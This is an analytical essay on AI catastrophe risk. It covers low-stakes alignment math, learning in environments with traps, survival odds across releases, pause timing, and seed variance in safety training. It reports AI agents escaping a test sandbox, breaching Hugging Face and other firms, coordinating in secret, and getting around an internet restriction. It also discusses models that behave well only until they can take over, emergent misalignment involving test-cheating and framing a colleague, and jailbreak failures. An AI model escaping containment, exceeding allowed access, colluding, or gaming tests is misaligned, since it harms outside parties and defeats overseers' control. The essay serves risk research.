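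Gan's plans for meeting a risk ceiling also depend on lessons carrying over, but neither Marks nor Yudkowsky has measured t. AI developers have an advantage that NASA lacked, since they can run a model thousands of times and change it after each run. But a capable AI system may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, whereas a valve behaves the same way whether or not engineers are watching it. Yudkowsky's cases leave out this advantage and understate this difficulty, so it is hard to estimate t from them.

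### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano has also tried to define when learning from mistakes is enough. In *Low-stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little, so people need to care only about a system's average behaviour over a long time. This requires developers to be able to collect new data and retrain a misbehaving system before it does anything irreversible.

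He measures success by comparing the total value a system produces with the total an aligned system would have produced. In a low-stakes setting the aim is to keep the shortfall to roughly

ρ × k × √T,

ignoring a constant factor. Here ρ is the most that a single decision can change the outcome, k is the delay before developers can retrain on the results of a decision, counted in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ is 1 and k is 10, the shortfall over 10,000 decisions is about 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is about 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. Mistakes continue, but their average cost shrinks towards zero.

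If one decision can destroy everything, ρ is as large as the whole value at stake. The formula then allows a shortfall larger than that value, so it guarantees nothing. This is the high-stakes setting, in which a single failure can cancel any number of successes and a good average gives little assurance. Christiano treats handling catastrophes as the other half of the alignment problem, and says it is not clear how to define that half precisely.

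The low-stakes result has been proved only for simple mathematical problems, which don't include neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, based on experiments and informal argument. He also warns that a world of low-stakes decisions can still go badly wrong. If people can't understand what their AI systems are doing, things may get worse through thousands of small changes that no one recognises as mistakes, and retraining can't correct errors that no one notices.

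The formula also suggests that developers can keep a system within the low-stakes setting by limiting what any one decision can do, which lowers ρ, or by noticing and correcting errors sooner, which lowers k. Faster systems make more decisions before anyone can respond, so k rises unless monitoring speeds up too.

### Learning in a world with traps

Computer scientists have studied what happens to learners that ignore this distinction. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually favours the actions that bring the highest rewards. Much of the theory assumes that the environment is ergodic, which in this field means that the learner can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Peters and Gell-Mann define the term differently, but an environment with an absorbing state such as ruin is not ergodic under either definition.

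Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop the assumption. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, which are guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible from the situation they are then in, in any environment that a computer program could describe. They also assume that no course of action leads to nearly perfect rewards forever. They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or reach a point where nothing it does could destroy it. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because people and machines with real power nearly always have some way to destroy themselves.

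The proof has two main steps.

1. The agent must try everything again and again. If it stopped trying some course of action, it would be ignoring the possibility that one more attempt would bring perfect rewards forever. An environment like that could look exactly like the real one up to that moment, so an agent with the guarantee cannot rule it out.
2. If some course of action keeps offering at least a chance ε of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. As n grows without limit, this falls to zero.

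The result is more striking because the guarantee is weak. An agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could inside the trap.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the date will never come, and it gives each future reward 10 percent less weight than the one before. At the start, trying the second action once has a higher expected value (0.5875) than the safe action (0.5). If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, it estimates the chance that the action will ever give a reward at about 1 in 103. The expected value of another attempt is then less than 0.46, so the agent sticks to the safe action,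 though it may miss a large reward by doing so.

The theorem applies to agents that explore forever and must succeed in every possible environment. AI developers don't have to do either, so the theorem doesn't prove that they will cause a catastrophe. But it does show that experimenting until everything has been learned is fatal when traps are still reachable.

### Asking for help

Learners can also explore less by relying on someone who already knows what is safe. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot if the agent is learning to fly. In the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

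Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that tries to maximise its chance of surviving every round. This chance is the product of its scores for the individual rounds, where each score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner never sees the scores. It can ask a mentor what to do, but the share of rounds in which it asks must fall towards zero.

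The goal is for the total gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the learner's to disappear, which is much stricter than the usual goal of a small average error. Suppose a learner's average risk per round over T rounds is 1/√T. After 10,000 rounds the average is only 1 percent, but the risks add up to 100, so the learner has almost certainly had a catastrophe.

In general, a learner that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes can't happen, the learner can match the mentor's safety while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to a learner that also seeks rewards. This learner mostly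 follows an ordinary learning method and asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar.

These results rely on a condition called local generalisation. Suppose the learner is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round must then differ from what the mentor's action for x would have given it by no more than

L × (distance between x and x′),

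where L is a fixed number. If L is 0.01, advice from a situation one unit away costs at most one percentage point of safety, while advice from 50 units away could cost 50 points. The learner stays safe by asking for help whenever the nearest advice is too far away.

This closely matches, in formal terms, the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics. Christiano and Marks expect developers to move in small steps, each close enough to the last for earlier lessons to apply. Yudkowsky expects that a system that gains the power to take over will be far from anything seen before, however small the last training step was.

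The other obstacle is that these methods make a learner only about as safe as its mentor. They help little if the mentor doesn't know which actions are safe, and nobody has experience of running a superintelligence. Cohen and colleagues add that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous plans only because they are too complicated for her to think of. She might not recognise the danger if a machine proposed such a plan.

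### Building for recovery

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that society should prepare to recover from AI failures because it can't reliably predict them. They call this resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. The measures include early warning systems, incident reporting rules, whistleblower protection, and better defences for the things an attacker or a faulty AI system might damage. They think most of these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be like.

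They also expect failures to be noticed while they are still small, because a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake before an organisation trusts it with important decisions. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, for example, would never be trusted with anything more important. They acknowledge that a model might behave well only until it has more power, and that leading models have already shown some deception. But they regard this as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

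Catastrophic misalignment is, in their view, a speculative risk, meaning its true probability might be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the matter. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because astronomers could measure the asteroid's path from a distance, while some of the measurements that would show how an AI system behaves at full power require someone to build and run it.

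Narayanan and Kapoor admit that one group of measures they recommend, such as encouraging companies to release their models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once other people have copies, so changing course would only prevent mistakes in later releases. Their other proposals don't have this drawback, and someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears could support most of them. Governments may still be slow to act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

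### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents were only trying to solve the evaluation. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

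The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* notes that OpenAI disputed parts of an early Reuters report on the delay without saying which parts were wrong. OpenAI had said that its security team noticed unusual activity internally, but did not say when.

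According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI's technical report traced the behaviour to its research environment, where it had formed more than two months before the attack, and described the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, and that the agents also got into other companies' systems.

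METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Carlsmith had suggested that keeping AI agents from coordinating might be an important defence, but in this case that defence failed before anyone knew it was needed.

Other incidents also took time to emerge. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* cites two more cases that came to light late: a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It uses them to show that incidents may go unreported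 even under European law.

The companies responded by stopping some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI also drew up a plan covering containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. But on 20 September, an agent in another training run got around a restriction on internet access. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

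These failures were recoverable. People stopped the agents, investigated, and changed how they worked, and the companies could pause and restart training as they chose. This supports Christiano's and Marks's view that developers can learn from non-critical failures. The September incident suggests that the lessons from July were incomplete, or that OpenAI had not yet applied them all.

The July attack is less encouraging about the speed of correction. The agents finished a three-day intrusion a week before OpenAI identified them as its own, so a system able to do irreparable harm in three days would have finished before the correction began. In Christiano's terms, the attack was survivable because ρ was small, not because k was small. The incident also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that systems are first proven where little is at stake, because the test itself harmed outsiders.

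This evidence cannot show whether people would recover from a failure by a far more capable system. The agents in the July incident were pursuing a test score, and nobody has reported that they tried to permanently prevent OpenAI from correcting them. A more capable system with a reason to avoid correction might hide its activity for longer or disable the means of controlling it, as the faulty update accidentally did on Viking 1. The record is also selective, because nobody could report a failure that left no one in control.

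### Evidence that would settle the question

Developers could test how well lessons from weaker models carry over to more capable ones. Before training a more capable model, a company would use those lessons to predict, in writing, which failures would occur and how often its safeguards would catch them. Outside evaluators would then compare the predictions with the results. Predictions that stayed accurate across large jumps in capability would support Christiano and Marks, while errors that grew with the size of the jump would support Yudkowsky. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky has not made enough concrete predictions to test.

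Companies could also rehearse recovery. In a drill, one team would disable part of the monitoring or shutdown system without warning, and another would have to notice and regain control. The company would measure how long the second team took to detect the problem after the first sign, and how long it then took to contain it, and compare these times with how long an AI system would need to do serious damage. If detection and containment became faster as AI systems did, failures would be more likely to stay correctable.

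Developers would learn more from bad results than from good ones. If safeguards that worked on one model failed on the next, developers would find out while their models were still too weak to do irreparable harm. If the safeguards kept working, the models might still have behaved well only because they had no chance of taking over. Tools that reveal a model's aims directly would reduce this doubt, but Christiano wrote in 2022 that researchers could not yet meet their own standards for such tools. Without them, the most important evidence may concern Carlsmith's question about power, which is whether the people and systems outside an AI system could still stop it if it tried to take over.

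## Whether the risk of one round predicts the risk of the next

When nobody can recover from a failure, the important quantity is the chance of never having one. The formula used so far for that chance, (1 − p)^n, assumes that every round carries the same risk and that rounds are independent. A series of AI releases probably violates both assumptions, because successive systems share methods, staff and unsolved problems, and each is usually more capable than the one before.

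### A risk that every round shares

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its training method is sound. With even odds, every release carries either no risk of ruin or a 20 percent risk, and whichever it is stays the same throughout. The average risk is 10 percent per release. Compounding 10 percent over ten releases gives a 35 percent chance of survival, but the true chance is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8^10 = 0.554,

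or about 55 percent.

Two releases are enough to show the difference. Compounding the average risk of 0.1 gives a survival chance of 0.9² = 0.81. The true chance is 0.82, the average of 1 (if the risk is 0) and 0.8² = 0.64 (if the risk is 0.2). The extra 0.01 is the variance of the unknown risk. For two rounds, the chance of survival is always (1 − average risk)² plus this variance. The formula is longer for more rounds, but uncertainty about a constant risk still always raises the chance of survival above the compounded figure. This is because a graph of (1 − p)^n against p bends upwards, so its average over several possible risks is higher than its value at the average risk. In the dangerous world, most histories end early, so the risks of later rounds no longer affect them.

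The first release carries a 10 percent risk either way. But a safe release is more likely in the safe world, so each one raises the probability of that world.

| Safe releases so far | Chance of getting this far if the risk is 10% | Chance if it is 0 or 20% | Belief in the safe world | Risk of the next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 56% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% | 75% | 4.9% |
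| 10 | 35% | 55% | 90% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% | 99% | 0.2% |

After ten safe releases, the probability of being in the safe world is 0.5/0.554, or about 90 percent, and the estimated risk of the next release has fallen from 10 percent to 1.9 percent. Nobody has made anything safer, so a developer who watches the estimate fall might wrongly credit its own safety work.

The chance of survival levels off near 50 percent only because one of the two possible risks is exactly zero. If the risks were 0.1 and 19.9 percent, the chance of surviving ten releases would still be 55 percent, but the chance of surviving 1,000 would be 18 percent and would keep falling toward zero. Survival over a very long series therefore depends on how low the lower risk is, even though the danger of the next release depends mostly on how likely the higher risk is.

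A developer who learns by releasing also faces a 45 percent chance of ruin over the ten rounds. A test that could identify the dangerous world in advance would let the developer stop and avoid that risk.

### Reasoning from a spread of estimates

People's estimates of AI risk are at least as far apart as the two worlds in this example. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a Future Fund essay contest, treats that spread as a reason for optimism. Bates used a model by Carlsmith in which an AI catastrophe requires six successive steps, and asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each step was, given the ones before it. Multiplying their average answers gives a risk of 18.7 percent. Bates instead looked at the whole range of risks the answers could imply, and concluded that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent, with a best estimate of about 1.6 percent.

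The argument relies on a product of probabilities being small if any one of them is small. Suppose each of the six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 100 percent or 20 percent. The average for each step is 60 percent, and the product of the averages is 4.7 percent. But in about two thirds of cases at least three steps are at 20 percent, so the overall risk is 0.8 percent or less. In 1 case in 64, every step is at 100 percent and catastrophe is certain. Bates acknowledges that a pessimist could stress this high end of the range.

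The figure of 1.6 percent drew the most criticism. It is a geometric mean of odds, which describes a typical forecast but is a poor guide to the risk of a single round. In the example of 0 or 20 percent, the geometric mean is zero, yet the first release still has a 10 percent chance of ending everything. One critic calculated that the ordinary average of the results behind the 1.6 percent figure was 9.65 percent, six times as high. Bates replied that no single average should replace the full distribution. That is right for a long series, where the spread affects survival, but the danger of a single round depends only on the ordinary average.

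The argument also holds only if catastrophe requires every step. If there are two independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10 percent chance, the combined risk is 19 percent, and an unlikely step on one route does not lower the risk from the other. Bates accepts that the result holds only under quite specific assumptions about structure. The survey is also limited because respondents disagreed about what "alignment" meant, and because a spread of opinions can reflect mistakes as well as real uncertainty. The answers of the 14 self-described experts gave a higher product, 29.6 percent, though Bates suspects that people who worry about AI are more likely to become experts in it.

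These objections do not undermine Bates's practical advice to spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, starting with whether alignment is easy.

### The histories nobody sees

A round that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it, so any civilization that looks back on ten rounds will see ten safe ones, whether it is in the dangerous world or the safe one. Some people conclude that this record is no evidence of which world the civilization is in, and that someone who began with even odds should keep them after ten safe rounds and expect a 10 percent risk in the eleventh.

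Others treat survival as ordinary evidence of safety. Suppose 1,000 planets are in the safe situation and 1,000 are in the dangerous one. After ten rounds, all of the first group and about 107 of the second remain, so about 90 percent of the surviving planets were in the safe situation. Survivors who are 90 percent confident that theirs was one of them are therefore well calibrated. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds himself alive. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

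The question is harder if every planet faces the same risk, for example because alignment is equally difficult everywhere. In a large enough universe, some civilizations then survive ten rounds under either hypothesis, so the existence of survivors doesn't favour either one. Someone who gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers are in her position will compare 1,000 survivors with 107 and arrive at 90 percent again. Someone who treats herself as a random pick from the survivors, however many there are, will stay at 50 percent. Philosophers disagree about which rule is correct. The first seems better suited to a developer who set her odds before the series began and is now updating them.

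Some evidence avoids survivorship bias because it includes failures. The bias does affect Taleb and colleagues' argument that natural risks are tiny because life has lasted three billion years, since only survivors could observe that record. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. The estimate draws partly on how long other mammal species have lasted, including extinct species known from fossils. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be near misses and failures that harmed only a few people, because survivors could record them.

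### When the risk itself changes

Safe rounds are evidence about later rounds only if the later ones are similar. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* compares humanity with an ageing person. A person's chance of dying in the next year has a constant part and a part that grows exponentially with age. According to a claim known as Van Valen's law, species normally die out at a constant rate. New dangerous technologies add to the risk humanity faces, so its recent prospects may be more like a person's than a typical species'.

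Suppose the hazard of a developer's first release is 0.001 and each new generation doubles it. The hazards of the first nine releases add up to 0.511, and the tenth alone adds 0.512. A developer that has survived nine releases therefore takes about as much risk with the tenth as it did with all nine together. By contrast, the developer in the earlier table that halves its risk with each release has already taken most of its total risk by then.

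### Whether faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress often improves humanity's chance of surviving in the long run. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The danger accumulated at each level is the hazard multiplied by the time spent there, so passing through a range of levels twice as fast halves the danger in that range. If the hazard eventually falls fast enough for long-run survival to be possible, faster progress makes survival more likely. If it doesn't, speeding up temporarily makes no difference, because ruin is certain.

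In one of their examples, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and rising by 2 percent a year. Skipping ten years lowers the total hazard by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival from roughly 65 percent to 65.7 percent. Stopping forever would be much worse, since today's hazard would continue indefinitely. They also imagine repeatedly sending the world back to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs again each time, and eventually one would presumably end in catastrophe.

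Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue, as in Jones's model, that people will give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, because a year of life becomes worth more consumption to them. The hazard first rises as dangerous technologies arrive and then falls as people give up consumption to control them, much as pollution has been thought to do. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward, and the prospect of a richer future gives people a reason to be more careful today. In their main model, this makes long-run survival possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

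The conclusion can fail in several ways, most of them relevant to AI. For example, the danger may come from the advances themselves. If the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, doubling the speed multiplies the total danger of a given set of advances by 2^(ζ − 1).

| ζ | Effect of doubling the speed on total danger |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure state hazard) | Halves |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
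| 1 (pure step hazard) | No change |
| 1.5 | Rises by 41% |
| 2 | Doubles |

The middle row matches Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball that destroys whoever draws it. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites a commenter on an earlier draft who said that faster growth just means drawing the balls sooner. If developers in a hurry test each system less, ζ could exceed 1. Good policy can raise the break-even value of ζ, because faster progress prompts people to take more precautions. This response works best for precautions that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, and less well for safety equipment that every laboratory needs separately.

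Safety also has to speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology at time t and the denominator represents protective measures that improve on a fixed schedule. If A is (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A is (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard grows without limit and ruin is certain. A commenter on the earlier draft cited a related argument by Yudkowsky that adding people and computing power speeds up work on unsafe AI more than work on safe AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's analysis of balanced acceleration does not cover an acceleration of AI alone.

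Governments also have to respond sensibly to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that governments are far from doing so. Growiec and Prettner point out that governments may never respond if an AI's values become fixed before people realise that growth is raising the risk.

The time horizon also matters. The discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* includes the objection that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and a very dangerous period lies ahead. Suppose today's hazard is 0.0001 a year, and getting through the dangerous period adds 0.7, after which everyone is safe. Stagnation is then safer for the first 7,000 years. Humanity must go through the dangerous period eventually if it is to last forever, but waiting a century adds only 0.01 to the total hazard, so the wait improves its chances of lasting forever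 if it lowers the hazard of that period by more than 0.01.

In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, goes too far in taking this to mean that risk has to be "outrun". If the safest rate is positive, stopping forever isn't the safest choice, but that doesn't show that the present rate is too slow or that a pause of a few years would be a mistake. According to one passage that 2PM quotes, faster growth increases the danger from new experiments if the hazard rises more than in proportion to their pace.

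### A slowdown and a pause

In Gan's model of the 18-month run to top-expert AI, the total hazard at full speed is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. State and step hazard each contribute about 0.69 of that total.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that an 18-month run would take 22.1 months if a lab halved the share of computing power it spends on improving AI. Progress at each stage would slow to 71 percent of its former speed, rather than to half, because of diminishing returns. Growth in the lab's computing power during the run would make up some of the lost time.

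Suppose the lab learns nothing about safety in the extra 4.1 months. Step hazard stays at 0.69 because the lab makes the same advances as before, but by the model's equations state hazard rises to 0.79 because the lab spends longer at each level. Total hazard is then 1.48, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 77 percent. If safety research instead continues at its usual monthly pace, the lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level, so total hazard falls to 1.08 and the chance of catastrophe to 66 percent.

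A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but existing systems stay in use. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start of the run, when these systems carry a hazard of only 0.00235 a month. With safety research continuing, the pause adds a hazard of 0.018. What the lab learns during that year cuts the hazard of the rest of the run from 1.39 to 0.49, for a total of 0.51. This total corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but Gan fitted the model to that figure, so the example shows how the hazards add up and is not evidence that a pause would work this well.

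A late pause instead raises the chance of catastrophe. Just before the end of the run, the hazard during a pause is about 0.6 a month. A one-month pause then would add about 0.57 to the cumulative hazard and raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 86 percent, because hardly any danger remains for the knowledge gained to reduce. At the usual rate of safety research, pausing stops being worthwhile in the model after month 15.9. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the run does. Neither calculation includes hazards from other sources, such as those that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* counts against delay.

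### Whether safety knowledge carries over

The AI Futures Project thinks extra time matters least while systems are weak, but in Gan's baseline the early months are the most valuable. The baseline assumes that everything a lab learns about safety stays fully useful for stronger models. Gan also tests what happens if half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end of the run, and if stronger models make safety research three times as productive. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its research computing power to safety. Without the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in every row.

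| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that carries over | Best month to start the pause | Risk if it starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Losing half the knowledge roughly doubles the risk that remains after the pause. A long wait is worthwhile only if early lessons fade and later research is much more productive, and even then it gains only three percentage points. The AI Futures Project could be right about timing, but only if both conditions hold.

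Gan's paper on computing power finds a similar dependence without a pause. If customers give up a fixed share of computing power to safety research throughout the run, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Doing most of that research early, with the same loss to customers, lowers it to 51 percent. Early research lowers the risk more because it protects nearly the whole run, but only if stronger models don't make it obsolete.

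Gan then asks what a regulator should do without knowing how well knowledge carries over. Among rules that fix the shares in advance, the degree of carry-over hardly affects which one to choose. At the paper's main budget, the rule chosen without this knowledge leaves at most 0.15 percentage points more risk than the best rule tested, unless safety work also speeds up AI progress. But the chosen rule still leaves a 98 percent chance of catastrophe in a bad case that combines weak safety research, poor carry-over and safety work that speeds up AI. A regulator could therefore choose a sensible rule without measuring carry-over, but couldn't know whether the next round would be safe enough to allow.

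### Several developers at once

Rounds can also overlap. If three developers each release a system with an independent 10 percent risk of ruin, the chance that everyone survives is 0.9³, or 73 percent. If the three systems are copies that fail in exactly the same circumstances, they carry a single shared risk and the chance is 90 percent. Developers' outcomes can also depend partly on independent luck and partly on a shared unknown, such as whether a common training method is sound.

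| Three developers, average risk 10% each | Survival after one round | Survival after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, known risk | 73% | 4% |
| Independent, but all at 0 or all at 20% | 76% | 50% |
| Copies, known risk | 90% | 35% |
| Copies, all at 0 or all at 20% | 90% | 55% |

Over one round, whether the systems are copies matters most. Over ten rounds, the developers' shared uncertainty about whether the world is dangerous or safe matters more, because three independent developers are almost certain to cause ruin if it is dangerous and never do if it is safe.

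Real copies of a model fall between the first and third rows. They share the same weights, but chance and circumstances can make them act differently. They can also influence one another, as OpenAI's agents did by exchanging messages in the July attack on Hugging Face. Only some joined in, so treating them either as separate gambles or as a single gamble would have been a mistake.

Similarity between AI systems is an advantage only when any single failure is enough to cause ruin. If people rely on some AI systems to stop others, they need at least one of these guards to work. Three guards that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail in 1 case in 1,000 if they are independent, but in 1 case in 10 if they are identical. A world that used one design everywhere would take fewer separate risks but would have no other design to rely on if that one failed.

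A safe record is also less informative when developers use similar systems. Ten safe rounds with three independent developers provide 30 trials, which raise belief in the safe world from 50 to 99.9 percent. If the developers all use copies of the same system, those rounds effectively provide only ten trials, and belief rises to 90 percent.

### Data that could tell the cases apart

To test whether risk carries over from one round to the next, researchers would have to count milder failures, because no rounds follow a failure that ends everything. Suppose many developers each make ten releases, and on average one release in ten has a serious but correctable failure. If every release carries the same independent risk, about 35 percent of developers will have no failures, and the number of failures per developer will have a variance of 0.9. If half of the developers have a sound method and never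 fail, while the other half fail in 20 percent of releases, about 55 percent will have no failures and the variance will be 1.8. A cause shared by all developers would raise or lower the failure rate across the whole industry, so comparing developers would not reveal it.

Researchers could separate state hazard from step hazard by comparing months in which a system stays unchanged with the weeks after an upgrade. A steady failure rate suggests state hazard, while failures that cluster around upgrades suggest step hazard. Researchers could also roughly estimate ζ by comparing periods with many upgrades to periods with few. If each upgrade causes more failures when developers release several in quick succession, ζ is probably above 1. They would first have to rule out changes in reporting, because a company may look harder for faults after an upgrade.

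Evaluators could measure how similar different companies' models are by giving them the same tests. If two models each fail 10 percent of the tests, they would both fail the same test about 1 percent of the time if their failures were independent, and 10 percent of the time if they were perfect copies. Some tests are harder than others for any model, so evaluators would need to compare tests of similar difficulty.

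All these comparisons assume that mild failures have the same causes as irrecoverable ones. A model that behaved well until it was able to take over would produce few mild failures, which could make a dangerous design look sound. Its copies at other companies would pass the same tests for the same reason.

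## How widely results vary, and what a failure-free record proves

Failures that do no lasting harm happen often enough for researchers to count them. Since 2025, some have trained a model several times using the same recipe to see how often its safeguards fail, and others have run a finished model on the same task many times.

### One recipe, several models

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports on two small language models that received further training on harmless questions and answers. The training weakened their safeguards in every case, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, a model trained with one random seed complied with 73 percent of 440 unsafe requests, while a model trained with another complied with 82 percent. Part of that gap comes from randomness in how the models generate text. The full spread is probably wider than the five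 seeds show, because a sixth model would have a one in three chance of falling outside their range.

Larger differences appear in research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave a language model coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. They then scored its misbehaviour elsewhere, for example whether it would frame a colleague at a simulated trading firm. Five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. In four other runs, the model first read thousands of documents that presented this kind of cheating as acceptable, to test whether this would prevent the wider misbehaviour. Those runs scored higher, between 0.37 and 0.55.

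Every run with the documents scored higher than every run without them. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, so if the documents made no difference, the four runs that used them would get the four highest scores only about 0.8 percent of the time. We can therefore be fairly confident that the documents raised scores, but not about how much. Someone who had trained one model of each kind could have found a gap as small as 0.01 or as large as 0.30.

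Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no rise in misbehaviour. The documents also made models learn to cheat faster and more reliably, which suggests that without them, whether a run went wrong depended partly on chance. If so, the average of a few runs would be a poor predictor of the next run.

Variation between runs can hide smaller effects. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two ways of rewarding a model during training and measures how much its actions depend on its written reasoning. Three runs that rewarded accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, while three that rewarded faithful reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each result was statistically significant against that run's own controls, so a researcher who had tried only one seed could have confidently reported an effect in the wrong direction.

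Some training is less erratic. *DACE* (2026) describes a safety training method that pits an attacking model against a defending one. Runs with three different random seeds scored within about a point of each other on tests of harmful behaviour, and the method's main advantages over a rival were ten to a hundred times the spread between seeds. But the repeated runs covered only one fairly small model.

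Some apparent variation between runs is noise in the tests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which control how strongly each batch of examples changes the model. They looked for a schedule that taught the advice equally well but caused less misbehaviour elsewhere. The differences they found shrank as they tested the models on more samples. They didn't vary the seed, so their result doesn't rule out that seeds affect misbehaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data can strongly affect emergent misalignment.

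More testing can't remove differences that arise in training. In their Greek experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test questions. If the test contributes 1 unit of variance and training contributes 2, testing one model on ten times as many questions reduces the total from 3 units to 2.1. Training three models and averaging their scores reduces it to 1.

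Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They attributed 49 percent of the variance in how often safeguards failed to the training data, 32 percent to the initial training run, and 19 percent to the seed of the later safety training. Most other researchers repeat only the later stages, so they may underestimate how much models trained from scratch would differ.

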